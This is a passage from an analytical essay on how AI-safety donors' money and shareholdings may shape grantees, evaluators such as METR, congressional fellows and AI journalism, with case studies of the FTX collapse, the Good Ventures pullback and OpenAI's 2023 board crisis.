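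People also reply that the fear of AI predates its rich backers. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines might eventually take control, the statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about machines that could design better machines, and MIRI was working on the danger before most of today's large donors took an interest. This history is a good answer to anyone who thinks billionaires invented the fear, but it is weaker against Gebru and Torres, who are more concerned with where the ideas came from than with who paid for them. Still, Turing and Good reached similar conclusions decades before the transhumanist movement, which Globaia dates to the late 1980s, so people can evidently worry about AI without sharing that movement's ideology.

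Another reply is that many safety researchers oppose the companies. Campos and Schiff describe one part of the field that mainly blames OpenAI and Anthropic for speeding up a dangerous technology, and another that campaigns for a pause, so it would be strange to say these people do public relations for the companies. Gebru and Torres could answer that someone can oppose a company and still make its product sound almost magically powerful, which may help it attract investors. Someone could study whether warnings of extinction have raised or lowered AI companies' valuations, but none of these authors has.

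The theory explains how the companies began more convincingly than how they grew. Longtermists' money was important at first, but the desire for profit is enough to explain most of the investment since then. A survey could check this by asking investors and staff which of the seven beliefs they hold and how much each affected their decision to invest or join.

### Linking donors' shares to their grants

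No published study appears to connect individual donors' AI shares with their grantees' choice of topics or conclusions. The method Bak-Coleman and colleagues used to study social media research would be a good start. A researcher could collect AI safety papers, match their authors to grant databases and career histories, and sort the papers by topic. The grants would be easier to trace than in social media research, because Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund publish many of theirs.

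The study would also need a comparison over time. Suppose T is the percentage of grants that a donor with AI shares gives to groups that want AI development halted, and C is the same percentage for a donor without such shares. The estimated effect of owning shares is

(T after − T before) − (C after − C before)

If the first donor falls from 10% to 6% after buying shares while the second falls from 10% to 9%, the estimate is −4 − (−1) = −3 percentage points. Subtracting the second donor's change accounts for events that affected everyone, such as the release of ChatGPT.

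This could still mislead, because donors don't buy shares at random. Someone who comes to trust Anthropic may buy its stock and lose interest in a halt for the same reason. Changes in the share price would be more useful to study, because they alter how much money a donor has at stake without the donor making a decision. Anthropic's share price rose more than 300-fold between its first funding round and its IPO. If donors who held the stock cut their support for Anthropic's critics as the price rose, and donors with no AI shares did not, financial interest would be a more plausible explanation. But the price rose partly because AI improved, which could also have changed what shareholders believed about AI.

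Small samples are another problem. Even a simple comparison between two groups of donors would need about 720 grants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 6%. Only a few donors make that many grants in AI safety, and Delaney and colleagues found just 80 company papers in two and a half years. A study might therefore detect a large effect but miss a moderate one, so a negative result would not prove that shares have no influence.

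Researchers would have to look at what grantees say as well as who funds them. DAIR named the Ford Foundation among its first funders in 2021, and the foundation bought some of FTX's Anthropic shares in 2024. A simple network map would connect DAIR to Anthropic through Ford, although DAIR opposes building AGI. Because the grant came first, the case doesn't show how owning the shares affects a donor's choices.

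The missing information is mostly about the investors, since outsiders don't know how many Anthropic shares Tallinn, Schmidt, or Moskovitz and Tuna's non-profit still hold. Donors could make the study possible by publishing when they bought and sold AI shares, even without disclosing the amounts.

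## What happened when funders left or used their power

When donors stopped giving, some longtermist organisations shrank and others quickly found new donors, but there is little sign that researchers changed their conclusions. OpenAI replaced Elon Musk's donations with much larger investments from Microsoft. Its board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but staff and investors forced it to reinstate him within five days.

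### The collapse of FTX's Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Foundation launched the Future Fund in February 2022 to pay for longtermist projects. The fund planned to give at least $100 million that year and thought it might give $1 billion. *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022) reports that it had awarded $160 million by 1 September. About $32 million of its grants up to August were for AI safety. Over the whole year, Open Philanthropy gave about $73 million to AI safety and Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $7 million, so the Future Fund supplied 29% of the three funders' total.

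All the Future Fund's money came from one business, so having many people help choose its grants didn't protect the recipients when that business failed. The fund gave more than 100 outsiders budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars, and usually approved their choices within 72 hours. It also ran an open call that drew over 1,700 applications, and funded 69 of them.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the Future Fund's team announced the same day that they had resigned, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute (2023). The team thought the fund would be unable to pay most of its current grants, Fortune (2022) reported. A doctoral student in the philosophy of computer science had to leave Cambridge because his money never came, according to The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*.

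Grantees who had already received their money could also lose it. American law lets a bankrupt company's administrators demand the return of some payments made in the 90 days before it filed, and sue over older payments too. FTX's administrators had until November 2024 to bring claims. Effective Ventures US, the charity that housed effective altruist projects, agreed to return about $22 million. Nover's *Hard Numbers* noted during Bankman-Fried's trial that the administrators were also considering reclaiming $6.5 million from the Center for AI Safety. The administrators told the court that suing many of the smaller recipients would cost more than it was worth.

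The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, voluntarily returned a $1.25 million grant from FTX. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC said the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, even if the law let ARC keep it. The decision was easy because ARC had spent little of the money and other supporters were willing to replace it. Open Philanthropy granted ARC the same amount that month. ARC returned the FTX money in 2024, minus legal and administrative costs.

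Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong and the Lighthaven conference campus in Berkeley, had a much harder time. FTX had encouraged it to expand aggressively. FTX's administrators later tried to recover $4.9 million sent in 2022 to the Center for Applied Rationality, a closely connected charity, according to Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue*. The case reached court in May 2024, and the next month the two sides agreed to extend the deadline for a response, according to PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024).

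Lightcone eventually returned about half of what FTX had given it and spent another 15% on legal fees, according to its fundraising appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*. Its annual budget fell from $8 million to $3 million. Vitalik Buterin and another cryptocurrency founder, Jed McCaleb, each gave it $1 million in 2023. Tallinn helped pay for the settlement with an advance on future grants. He expects to pay only half of any grant his fund's recommenders award Lightcone until it has in effect repaid $1.29 million.

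Open Philanthropy invited applications from other stranded grantees who worked on its longtermist priorities. It gave the University of Maryland $350,000 over three years for Tom Goldstein's research on how neural networks generalise, and spent another $753,162 helping former grantees with career transitions. Goldstein's research is an example of a project that received money from another donor. The career grants suggest that some people stopped or changed their work, but don't show what they did next.

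These rescues made the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy. Among the three funders above, the Herfindahl index of concentration was 0.51 in 2022 with the Future Fund and would have been 0.84 without it. Tallinn's fund increased its giving, with about $13 million for AI safety in the first round of 2023, but even the rescued grantees now needed the approval of one of the few donors left.

FTX's customers got back more than their lawyers had first expected. Administrators found missing assets, cryptocurrency prices recovered, and the sale of FTX's Anthropic shares helped, according to Fortune (2025). Repayments were based on prices from the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, so customers missed the later rise in cryptocurrency prices.

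### Good Ventures narrows its giving

In June 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, announced that it would leave several small areas. Together they made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and less than 10% of any one focus area. It didn't publish a list, but grantees and Open Philanthropy staff have identified several:

- the welfare of wild animals and of farmed shrimp and insects
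- digital minds, meaning whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally
- building the rationalist community around LessWrong
- some AI policy work on the political right.

Good Ventures said that it had expanded too fast for its leaders to engage properly with every subject. It stressed that it had made the decision itself, not Open Philanthropy's staff, and that it was not judging the value of the work. Because the stated reason for leaving was not poor research, the episode is an unusually useful test of what happens to good research when a donor leaves.

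Lightcone's appeal supports this account, although Lightcone has an obvious interest in looking good. It reproduces Open Philanthropy's own estimates from a 2020 survey of people working on its priorities. LessWrong's estimated cost was about $46 per unit of impact, compared with $88 for the careers charity 80,000 Hours and $223 for the Centre for Effective Altruism. But Lightcone's troubles began before the announcement. In 2023 Open Philanthropy had already given it a $370,000 "exit grant" for its work outside LessWrong and new projects.

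Moskovitz gave more personal reasons on the Effective Altruism Forum. He felt responsible for what his money paid for, and objected to finding that he had funded a platform for "somebody I personally loathe". Rationalists try to judge ideas separately from their associations, and he blamed this norm for allowing such speakers in. He also had limited energy to defend causes he had doubts about, such as insect welfare, and worried about retribution for his political work. Critics accused him of protecting his reputation, but he considered that description too narrow.

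Money and politics may also explain part of the change. Berger (2025) wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that Good Ventures was approaching the level of spending its founders wanted, and that Open Philanthropy was turning to other donors. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, said Open Philanthropy avoided anything associated with the American right, but others pointed to its past grants to the Niskanen Center, a centrist think tank with libertarian roots, and to a criminal justice project at the American Conservative Union. In October 2025 Good Ventures became willing to consider more AI policy work on the right, which suggests it had been turning some down.

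Several grantees described the results in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, a forum discussion later in 2024:

| Organisation | Work affected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wild Animal Initiative | Wild animal welfare | The Navigation Fund filled the gap through 2026 |
| Shrimp Welfare Project | Farmed shrimp | The same fund added about a year of support |
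| Rethink Priorities | Insects, wild animals and digital minds | Insect work secured funding through 2026, but some other work did not |
| Arthropoda Foundation | Insect sentience and welfare | It formed to help scientists who had lost grants, but replaced only part of the money |

The Shrimp Welfare Project had relied on Open Philanthropy for 80–90% of its income. Most of the other grantees also kept working on the same subjects, as we would expect if the donor had been funding people who already cared about them. The Navigation Fund is McCaleb's foundation, so grantees often replaced one technology founder's money with another's. The new funding also lasts for a fixed period, so these organisations may face the same problem when it ends.

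Lightcone found it harder to replace its funding, even from donors who liked its work. Around half of the recommenders for Tallinn's fund had to stay out of decisions about Lightcone because they were friends with its staff. This rule protects the fund against favouritism, but it can also make it hard for an organisation with many friends in a small field to get a grant.

The episode also provided some direct evidence that a donor can discourage people without giving orders. Habryka told Moskovitz that his decisions had made Open Philanthropy's staff less willing to work with Lightcone. Moskovitz agreed, writing that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions", though he hadn't intended one. He also wrote that "my apparent power comes from not having alternate funding sources." The effect they described was on grantmakers' willingness to support an organisation, and neither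 man said that a researcher had changed a finding.

### OpenAI's board removes Altman

OpenAI's founders had put its commercial business under the control of a non-profit board on which investors had no vote. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors voted to remove Altman as chief executive. Two of the four had clear ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy before joining a Georgetown University research centre that Open Philanthropy had helped to start with $55 million, and Tasha McCauley had been a trustee of the British branch of Effective Ventures. Toner joined OpenAI's board in 2021, the year Holden Karnofsky left.

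The other two were OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora. D'Angelo also sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company, Asana. This ties him to a donor but isn't evidence of the donor's views. Toner and McCauley's beliefs can't fully explain the decision, because they needed both men's votes.

The board said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Toner gave details in a May 2024 podcast interview. She said that directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman hadn't told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about safety procedures. She also accused him of trying to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's conduct unfavourably with Anthropic's.

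A law firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI found that it arose from a breakdown of trust, not from concern about product safety or the pace of development. The firm concluded that his conduct did not require his removal, and OpenAI's new board expressed full confidence in him.

In October 2025, Sutskever testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other, and had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He also described unsuccessful talks about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, held over the weekend after the dismissal. His evidence is more consistent with the directors acting out of distrust of Altman than with the popular story that effective altruists tried to stop a dangerous new model.

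Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Sutskever signed it too, although he was one of the directors. Many employees had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion. Investors also pressed for Altman's return. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that he would come back, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

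Toner and McCauley later argued that AI companies can't reliably govern themselves when there are large profits to be made. The crisis partly supports them, since the directors had all the formal power they needed but could not keep the company running without its staff. However, the board gave employees almost no explanation, and many may have trusted Altman for reasons unrelated to money. The board might have had more success if it had shown staff its evidence. The crisis is therefore a poor test of whether directors can refuse to release a dangerous product, because employees might support that refusal more readily than the unexplained removal of a popular leader.

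Some of OpenAI's safety research also suffered in the following months. In July 2023 the company had set up a team to work on controlling superintelligent AI and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike said that safety had come second to products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. The directors' defeat may have weakened the team's position, but Leike said he had disagreed with the company's leaders for some time.

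### Musk leaves OpenAI

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. The company said at the time that this would avoid a conflict with Tesla's work on AI. In 2024, after Musk sued it, OpenAI published emails and a statement in which the main disagreement was over control. The founders had agreed in 2017 that they needed a for-profit company to raise enough money. Musk wanted most of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. He later suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, and the other founders refused both proposals.

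According to OpenAI, Musk withheld funding during those talks, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries and running costs. By some accounts Musk kept giving until 2020, so his donations may have ended less abruptly than his role on the board. But Hoffman's help shows that OpenAI could keep going without its best-known donor until it found an alternative.

OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. The plan for a for-profit company came before Musk's departure, and Musk wrote in late 2018 that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough. If he had kept giving at his earlier rate, OpenAI would probably still have needed a large investor, though perhaps a little later.

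At least one important line of safety research continued after Musk left OpenAI. In 2017, OpenAI researchers, including Christiano and Dario Amodei, had published work with DeepMind on training AI with human feedback. OpenAI extended the method to language models in 2019 and 2020, and later used it to train ChatGPT. The research didn't depend on Musk, but we can't tell how it would have fared without any safety-minded donor, because Open Philanthropy's three-year grant covered much of the same period.

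### Why these episodes say more about budgets than beliefs

| Episode | Who filled the gap | What else was going on |
|---|---|---|
| FTX collapses, 2022 | Open Philanthropy, Tallinn and individual donors, in part | OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days later |
| Good Ventures leaves some areas, 2024 | Mainly the Navigation Fund, in part | Good Ventures was giving more to AI safety overall |
| OpenAI's board removes Altman, 2023 | Nobody, because Altman returned | Staff were about to sell shares |
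| Musk leaves OpenAI, 2018 | Hoffman, then Microsoft | OpenAI already planned a for-profit company |

The grant cases show dependence most clearly, because losing a grant affects a budget almost at once. Lightcone's budget, for example, fell by more than half after two of its three main funders stopped paying. OpenAI was less dependent on its donors because it could offer investors a share of future profits. A small research charity can't offer that, although Lightcone raised more money by renting out Lighthaven.

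A change in researchers' conclusions is much harder to detect. ChatGPT changed what nearly everyone in AI studied, so a former FTX grantee who switched to language models in 2023 may have done so because of ChatGPT rather than the loss of FTX money. To separate the two causes, we would need to compare former grantees with similar researchers who kept their funding.

A researcher whose funding moves from the Future Fund to Open Philanthropy still depends on a longtermist donor worried about AI. If she had been softening her conclusions to please the first donor, she would have much the same reason to keep doing so. If her opinions stay the same, that could mean either that money never influenced her or that her incentives didn't change.

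Researchers who fail to find new funding can also distort the comparison. Suppose a departing donor supported 100 people, half of whom agreed with its view of AI. If 80% of those who agreed found new grants but only 40% of the others did, the share holding the donor's view would rise from 50% to 67% (40 of the 60 people still working). Anyone who studied only the papers of those 60 might wrongly conclude that the donor had persuaded some of them.

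The Future Fund's records might allow a better test. Some grantees received their money just before mid-August 2022, when the 90-day period for recovering payments began, and others just after. The two groups were probably similar, but the second was at greater risk of having to pay the money back. Researchers could compare how many in each group stayed in the field and what they published. The comparison would be imperfect because administrators could also pursue older payments. It would also measure the effect of financial insecurity more than the effect of Bankman-Fried's opinions.

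Work on digital minds is another possible test of whether funders shape research, because Good Ventures stopped supporting new work in 2024 and became open to it again in October 2025. If this research had slowed and then recovered while similar subjects grew steadily, Good Ventures' decisions would be a plausible cause. But Anthropic started its own research programme on the welfare of AI models in April 2025, so a recovery might have begun without Good Ventures.

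## Evaluators, policy advisers and journalists paid by the same donors

Several donors who fund AI safety research also fund organisations that evaluate AI companies, advise governments or report on AI. Donors' influence could do more harm here than in most research, because regulators and customers may act on an evaluator's verdict long before anyone can check it. METR, the best-known evaluator, has openly criticised Anthropic, in which some of METR's donors had invested. But evaluators' conflict-of-interest rules cover their staff much better than their donors.

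### METR's donors

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a non-profit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier ones. Its named supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding programme run by the conference organiser TED), the Pew and Packard foundations, Britain's AI Security Institute, Longview's pooled funds, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

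In an earlier fundraising post, METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its budget. Anthropic's staff have since pledged billions of dollars in stock to charity. METR's newer, stricter rule could therefore cost it a lot of money, which is good evidence that it takes the problem seriously.

However, the rule doesn't exclude investors. Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt, whose money funds two of METR's supporters, invested early in Anthropic, and Jane Street later bought some of FTX's shares in the company. An Anthropic engineer with $100,000 of stock can't donate to METR but an outside investor with $100 million of it can, even though both gain if the share price rises. METR has some reason to treat them differently, since Anthropic could pressure an employee through her job and has no such power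 over an outside investor like Tallinn.

METR doesn't name Coefficient Giving among its supporters, but Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Coefficient Giving's money still reaches it through the RAND Corporation, a large think tank. He points out that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving paid for. He suspects that Coefficient Giving expected RAND to pass the money to METR, but admits he can't prove it. Ajeya Cotra, who used to lead technical AI safety grantmaking at Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), now works at METR.

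AI companies also let METR use their models free of charge. Gyges points out that this access would be worth many millions of dollars if METR could resell it, and concludes that refusing cash doesn't make METR independent. METR's need for the access probably matters more than the resale value, since it can't test an unreleased model that a company won't let it use. METR's staff therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, even though any company that cut METR off after a critical report would attract bad publicity.

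Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He writes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to step aside. Under METR's conflict policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, staff must write down every potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read the list would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The test is sensible, but staff have to guess what the outsider would think. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly.

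METR defends its closeness to the industry by arguing that companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on fine details of how they train their models. It says it therefore needs to hire people who might otherwise work at those companies, and has to compete with the salaries they offer. An evaluator with no personal ties to the industry would find it easier to be impartial but might miss more.

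### Redwood Research and OpenAI's agents

Redwood Research depends much more on one donor, Coefficient Giving. It was still an obvious choice to help OpenAI investigate the Hugging Face hack, because it researches how to control models that can't be trusted.

This conflict of interest is strange because it runs in the opposite direction from the one critics usually describe. Moskovitz and Tuna had given their shares in Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, to a non-profit they chose. If their interest in Anthropic had any effect, it might have favoured a harsh report on OpenAI. But an alarming report could also have lowered the price of all AI shares, including Anthropic's. So we can't correct for a donor's holdings by assuming they always make an evaluator too kind.

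Redwood's dependence on Coefficient Giving also protects it from OpenAI, which can't threaten to cut funding it doesn't provide. OpenAI might want leniency in a particular investigation, while a philanthropic funder's preferences are more likely to affect which problems Redwood works on over several years.

### The evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, the group of twelve organisations that Bak-Coleman mapped, publishes a standard called AEF-1. Evaluators who follow it must meet minimum conditions for independence and fill in a checklist about each evaluation. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists the standard's authors, among them Conrad Stosz, Charles Foster and Samira Nedungadi. They work for Transluce, METR and SecureBio, which all evaluate AI models and adopted the standard early. New professions often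 write their own rules, but these authors have an interest in rules that their employers can meet.

After Bak-Coleman published his map, people involved in the project sent him AEF-1 as an answer. He replied with a second post. In it, Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, complains that the standard runs to about 19 pages but ignores the large literature on conflicts of interest in other fields. His main objections are easiest to judge next to the wording he quotes:

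| Objection | Relevant part of AEF-1 | Is he right? |
|---|---|---|
| It misses recent jobs | Asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the company or its direct competitors | Yes, for this question |
| It misses pending job offers | The same question | Yes, though evaluators must also disclose potential conflicts in general |
| A competitor could control the evaluator | Bars control by the company under evaluation; evaluators must disclose a competitor's stake | Partly, because the stake would be public |
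| Donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies | Bars financial control by the company under evaluation | Yes, in that a donor who owns shares in a company isn't the company |

Bak-Coleman cites Tom Cunningham as an example of recent employment. Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI. The report's checklist does not mention his old job. There is no sign that the job affected his work, but readers of a medical journal would expect a similar tie to be disclosed. *PNAS* treats competing interests as relevant for 48 months.

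The most serious example is METR's assessment of Anthropic shortly before the company went public. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosure that one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist accurately recorded "No" for simultaneous employment and had no question about job offers. This gap did no harm here because METR disclosed the talks anyway, but a less scrupulous evaluator could have given the same answer without mentioning them.

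Bak-Coleman gives Goodfire, an interpretability company, as an example of an evaluator with ties to a competitor. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and OpenAI named it as one of its outside assessors in November 2026. He adds that the announcements give no sign that Anthropic controls Goodfire. The AI Evaluator Forum's more recent open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), calls for evaluators that no frontier AI company owns or governs, which would rule out control by a competitor as well as by the company under evaluation. It doesn't settle what to do about small shareholdings, and Anthropic's stake in Goodfire may be one.

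The letter also opposes any payment that depends on what an evaluator finds, and asks for funding that would continue even if a company disliked the results. It doesn't mention shares that an evaluator's donors own. More than 100 people signed it, including Joy Buolamwini, known for her research on bias in face recognition, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who is sceptical of many claims about superintelligence. So support for independent evaluators extends well beyond effective altruism.

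Bak-Coleman also objects that an evaluator who wants a company to invite her back has a reason to be gentle, even if nobody offers her money or a job. This is harder to fix with a checklist, because AEF-1 can require her to disclose the terms of her current access, but she may not know whether the hope of future access affected her judgement.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Between September and November 2026, METR published several assessments of Anthropic on different terms:

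| Date | Subject | Anthropic's rights | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Claude Mythos 5.1, before release | To review and edit METR's summary | METR approved the final text |
| 20 October | Anthropic's claim that the risk from misaligned models was low | To redact the review or veto it | No redactions |
| 5 November | How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research | To redact non-public information | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

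For the September summary, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten working days of access. It called the work preliminary.

The October review is the most useful evidence about METR's independence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They gave little credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate" to rule out misalignment confidently. They made small changes to the review after hearing from Anthropic but kept their conclusions.

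The review shows that METR's staff will criticise a company that gives them free access, even when the company could stop publication. But METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, and nothing in the review required Anthropic to delay a product, so the review doesn't show that METR's staff would announce a result that seriously harmed the company.

As a rough calculation, suppose we initially think METR is equally likely to be independent or under Anthropic's influence. An independent evaluator would criticise a weak report this strongly, say, 80% of the time, and an influenced one 40% of the time, partly to protect its reputation. The criticism then raises the chance that METR is independent from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 67%. METR's agreement that the risk was low barely changes this, because both kinds of evaluator would probably have agreed if the risk really was low. We would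 learn much more if METR concluded that the risk was high and Anthropic wanted to release the model anyway.

Anthropic's right of veto further weakens the favourable evidence, because outsiders might never hear of a blocked review. Later terms were better, and for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR could reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered to its findings. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers. This may well be true, but readers still have to trust METR on much of the reasoning.

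In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR again agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. So METR has disagreed with Anthropic about how good the evidence is and how near the danger may be, but not about the overall verdict.

Some critics think evaluations can do harm even when they are honest. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, by a writer who wants to prevent extinction from superintelligence, argues that the safety community's flagship project has ended up helping the AI companies. A government that sees outside experts testing each model may decide it doesn't need to pass a law. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect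 AI companies than people". Gyges adds that METR has about 35 employees and no legal authority, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators with bank supervisors but didn't mention that a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

### Fellows in Congress and money for think tanks

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI advisers throughout Washington via a non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon, which began with nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy, trains fellows with technical knowledge and pays their salaries while they work in congressional offices, federal agencies or think tanks. Critics told Politico that the fellows would draw attention away from AI's present harms and towards the risk of extinction, and might encourage licensing rules that suited the largest AI companies.

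Horizon denies having a policy agenda, and the offices choose and supervise the fellows. For decades, Congress has hosted fellows paid by outside groups, because it can't afford many technical experts. Politico reported two months later that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and others had also helped to fund AI fellows through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. An office that refused all such help would probably rely more on lobbyists.

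A fellow can affect policy without instructions from a donor. If most applicants for an AI fellowship already worry about extinction, most of the fellows' advice will reflect that worry. Researchers could test for this by comparing how many bills and hearings on each kind of AI risk came from offices that got a fellow and from offices that wanted one but didn't get one. The two groups of offices would need to be similar beforehand, since a senator who already worries about extinction may be more eager to host a fellow.

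The closest reported link between a donor's money and a particular policy is at RAND. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity, and that its staff had helped with President Biden's executive order on AI. The order required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. RAND's head, Jason Matheny, was also a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust when Biden signed the order. He left the trust that December to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work.

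This shows that people funded by a longtermist donor helped shape an important rule, but not that the donor dictated it or that Biden's officials would have left it out without RAND. The $15 million was around 4% of RAND's income, most of which comes from the American government, so Open Philanthropy could not have threatened RAND as a whole. RAND's AI researchers may have depended on the money much more. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

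Open Philanthropy had more potential power over Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, because it helped fund the centre's launch. But much of the centre's research has been on China, computer chips and skilled immigration, and it hasn't become a campaign about extinction. Its work on chips does suit donors who want American companies to stay ahead, though many officials with no connection to longtermism want that too.

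### Journalism

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism gives reporters stipends to cover AI at established news organisations such as Time and NBC News. It also publishes Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. The stipends pay for reporting that many newsrooms can't afford, and editors at the host organisation decide what to publish.

A donor who pays for more AI reporters can change which problems readers think are most important, even if every story is accurate. Suppose a newspaper has two technology reporters who each write 50 stories a year, five of them about the dangers of advanced AI. A donor then pays for a third reporter, who also writes 50 stories a year, 40 of them about those dangers. The number of stories on the subject rises from 10 to 50, and their share of the technology coverage rises from 10% to a third.

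Transformer printed Hendrycks's accusation against grantmakers, which is some evidence against a simpler kind of influence. But we can't learn from one article what its editors decided not to pursue.

News organisations have financial ties to AI companies too. OpenAI pays several large publishers to use their articles, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that its owner, News Corp, could receive more than $250 million over five years. Readers who discount a Tarbell fellow's story because of who pays her should be at least as careful with coverage of OpenAI in newspapers it pays.

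Sam Bankman-Fried's family foundation promised the investigative newsroom ProPublica $5 million for reporting on pandemics. It had paid about a third of this when FTX collapsed, and ProPublica said it would return the money.

### Do safety rules protect the leading companies?

In October 2025 David Sacks, who has called this network a "Doomer Industrial Complex", accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends the rules that govern it in its own favour. In his view, Anthropic frightens politicians into passing rules that it can afford to follow but smaller competitors can't.

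There is a sound economic argument behind this. Much of the cost of following a rule, such as writing safety plans and employing lawyers, is about the same for a small company as for a large one. Legislators can reduce the problem by exempting small companies. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which Anthropic supported, imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If compliance costs $5 million a year, the burden as a share of revenue would be:

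| Annual revenue | Rule covers everyone | Rule starts at $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% | 0% |
| $600 million | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| $60 billion | 0.008% | 0.008% |

The exemption protects start-ups almost completely. It doesn't help a medium-sized challenger, which would pay 0.8% of its revenue, a hundred times the share paid by a company close to Anthropic's size. But 0.8% is unlikely to decide whether the challenger survives. Sacks's argument would be much stronger against a licensing system that let a government refuse permission to train a model.

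The companies' behaviour also fits his theory poorly. In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. If safety rules mainly protected the leading companies, we would expect more of them to have supported it. Defenders of the theory can reply that the rules benefit whichever company can follow them most cheaply. Anthropic already writes detailed safety reports, so a law requiring them would cost it less than it would cost its competitors. That would explain why Anthropic supported the 2025 law, but so would its stated belief that AI is dangerous.

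In 2025 the New York Times counted at least 449 companies with ties to AI among Sacks's own investments. He disputed its account of his conflicts. His holdings don't make his argument wrong, just as Tallinn's don't make the case for safety research wrong.

### Money on the other side

Some billionaires oppose AI regulation, which also complicates the idea of a single billionaire-funded campaign. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others started Leading the Future, a political group that supports candidates who favour light AI regulation. It raised about $125 million that year, roughly 40 times what Open Philanthropy gave to start Horizon's fellowships. Meta has given tens of millions of dollars to separate political groups. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action,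 which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

Each side can say the other has more money, depending on what it counts. Leading the Future raised about six times what its opponents received from Anthropic. But Coefficient Giving committed almost three times as much to AI safety in 2025 as Leading the Future raised. Most of that money paid for research and training, and American law bars charities from supporting candidates, so it can't replace campaign money. It may still affect policy more over ten years, because it pays for the experts politicians consult.

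Elon Musk doesn't clearly belong to either side. He gave to the Future of Life Institute and supported SB 1047, then spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump and other Republicans in 2024.
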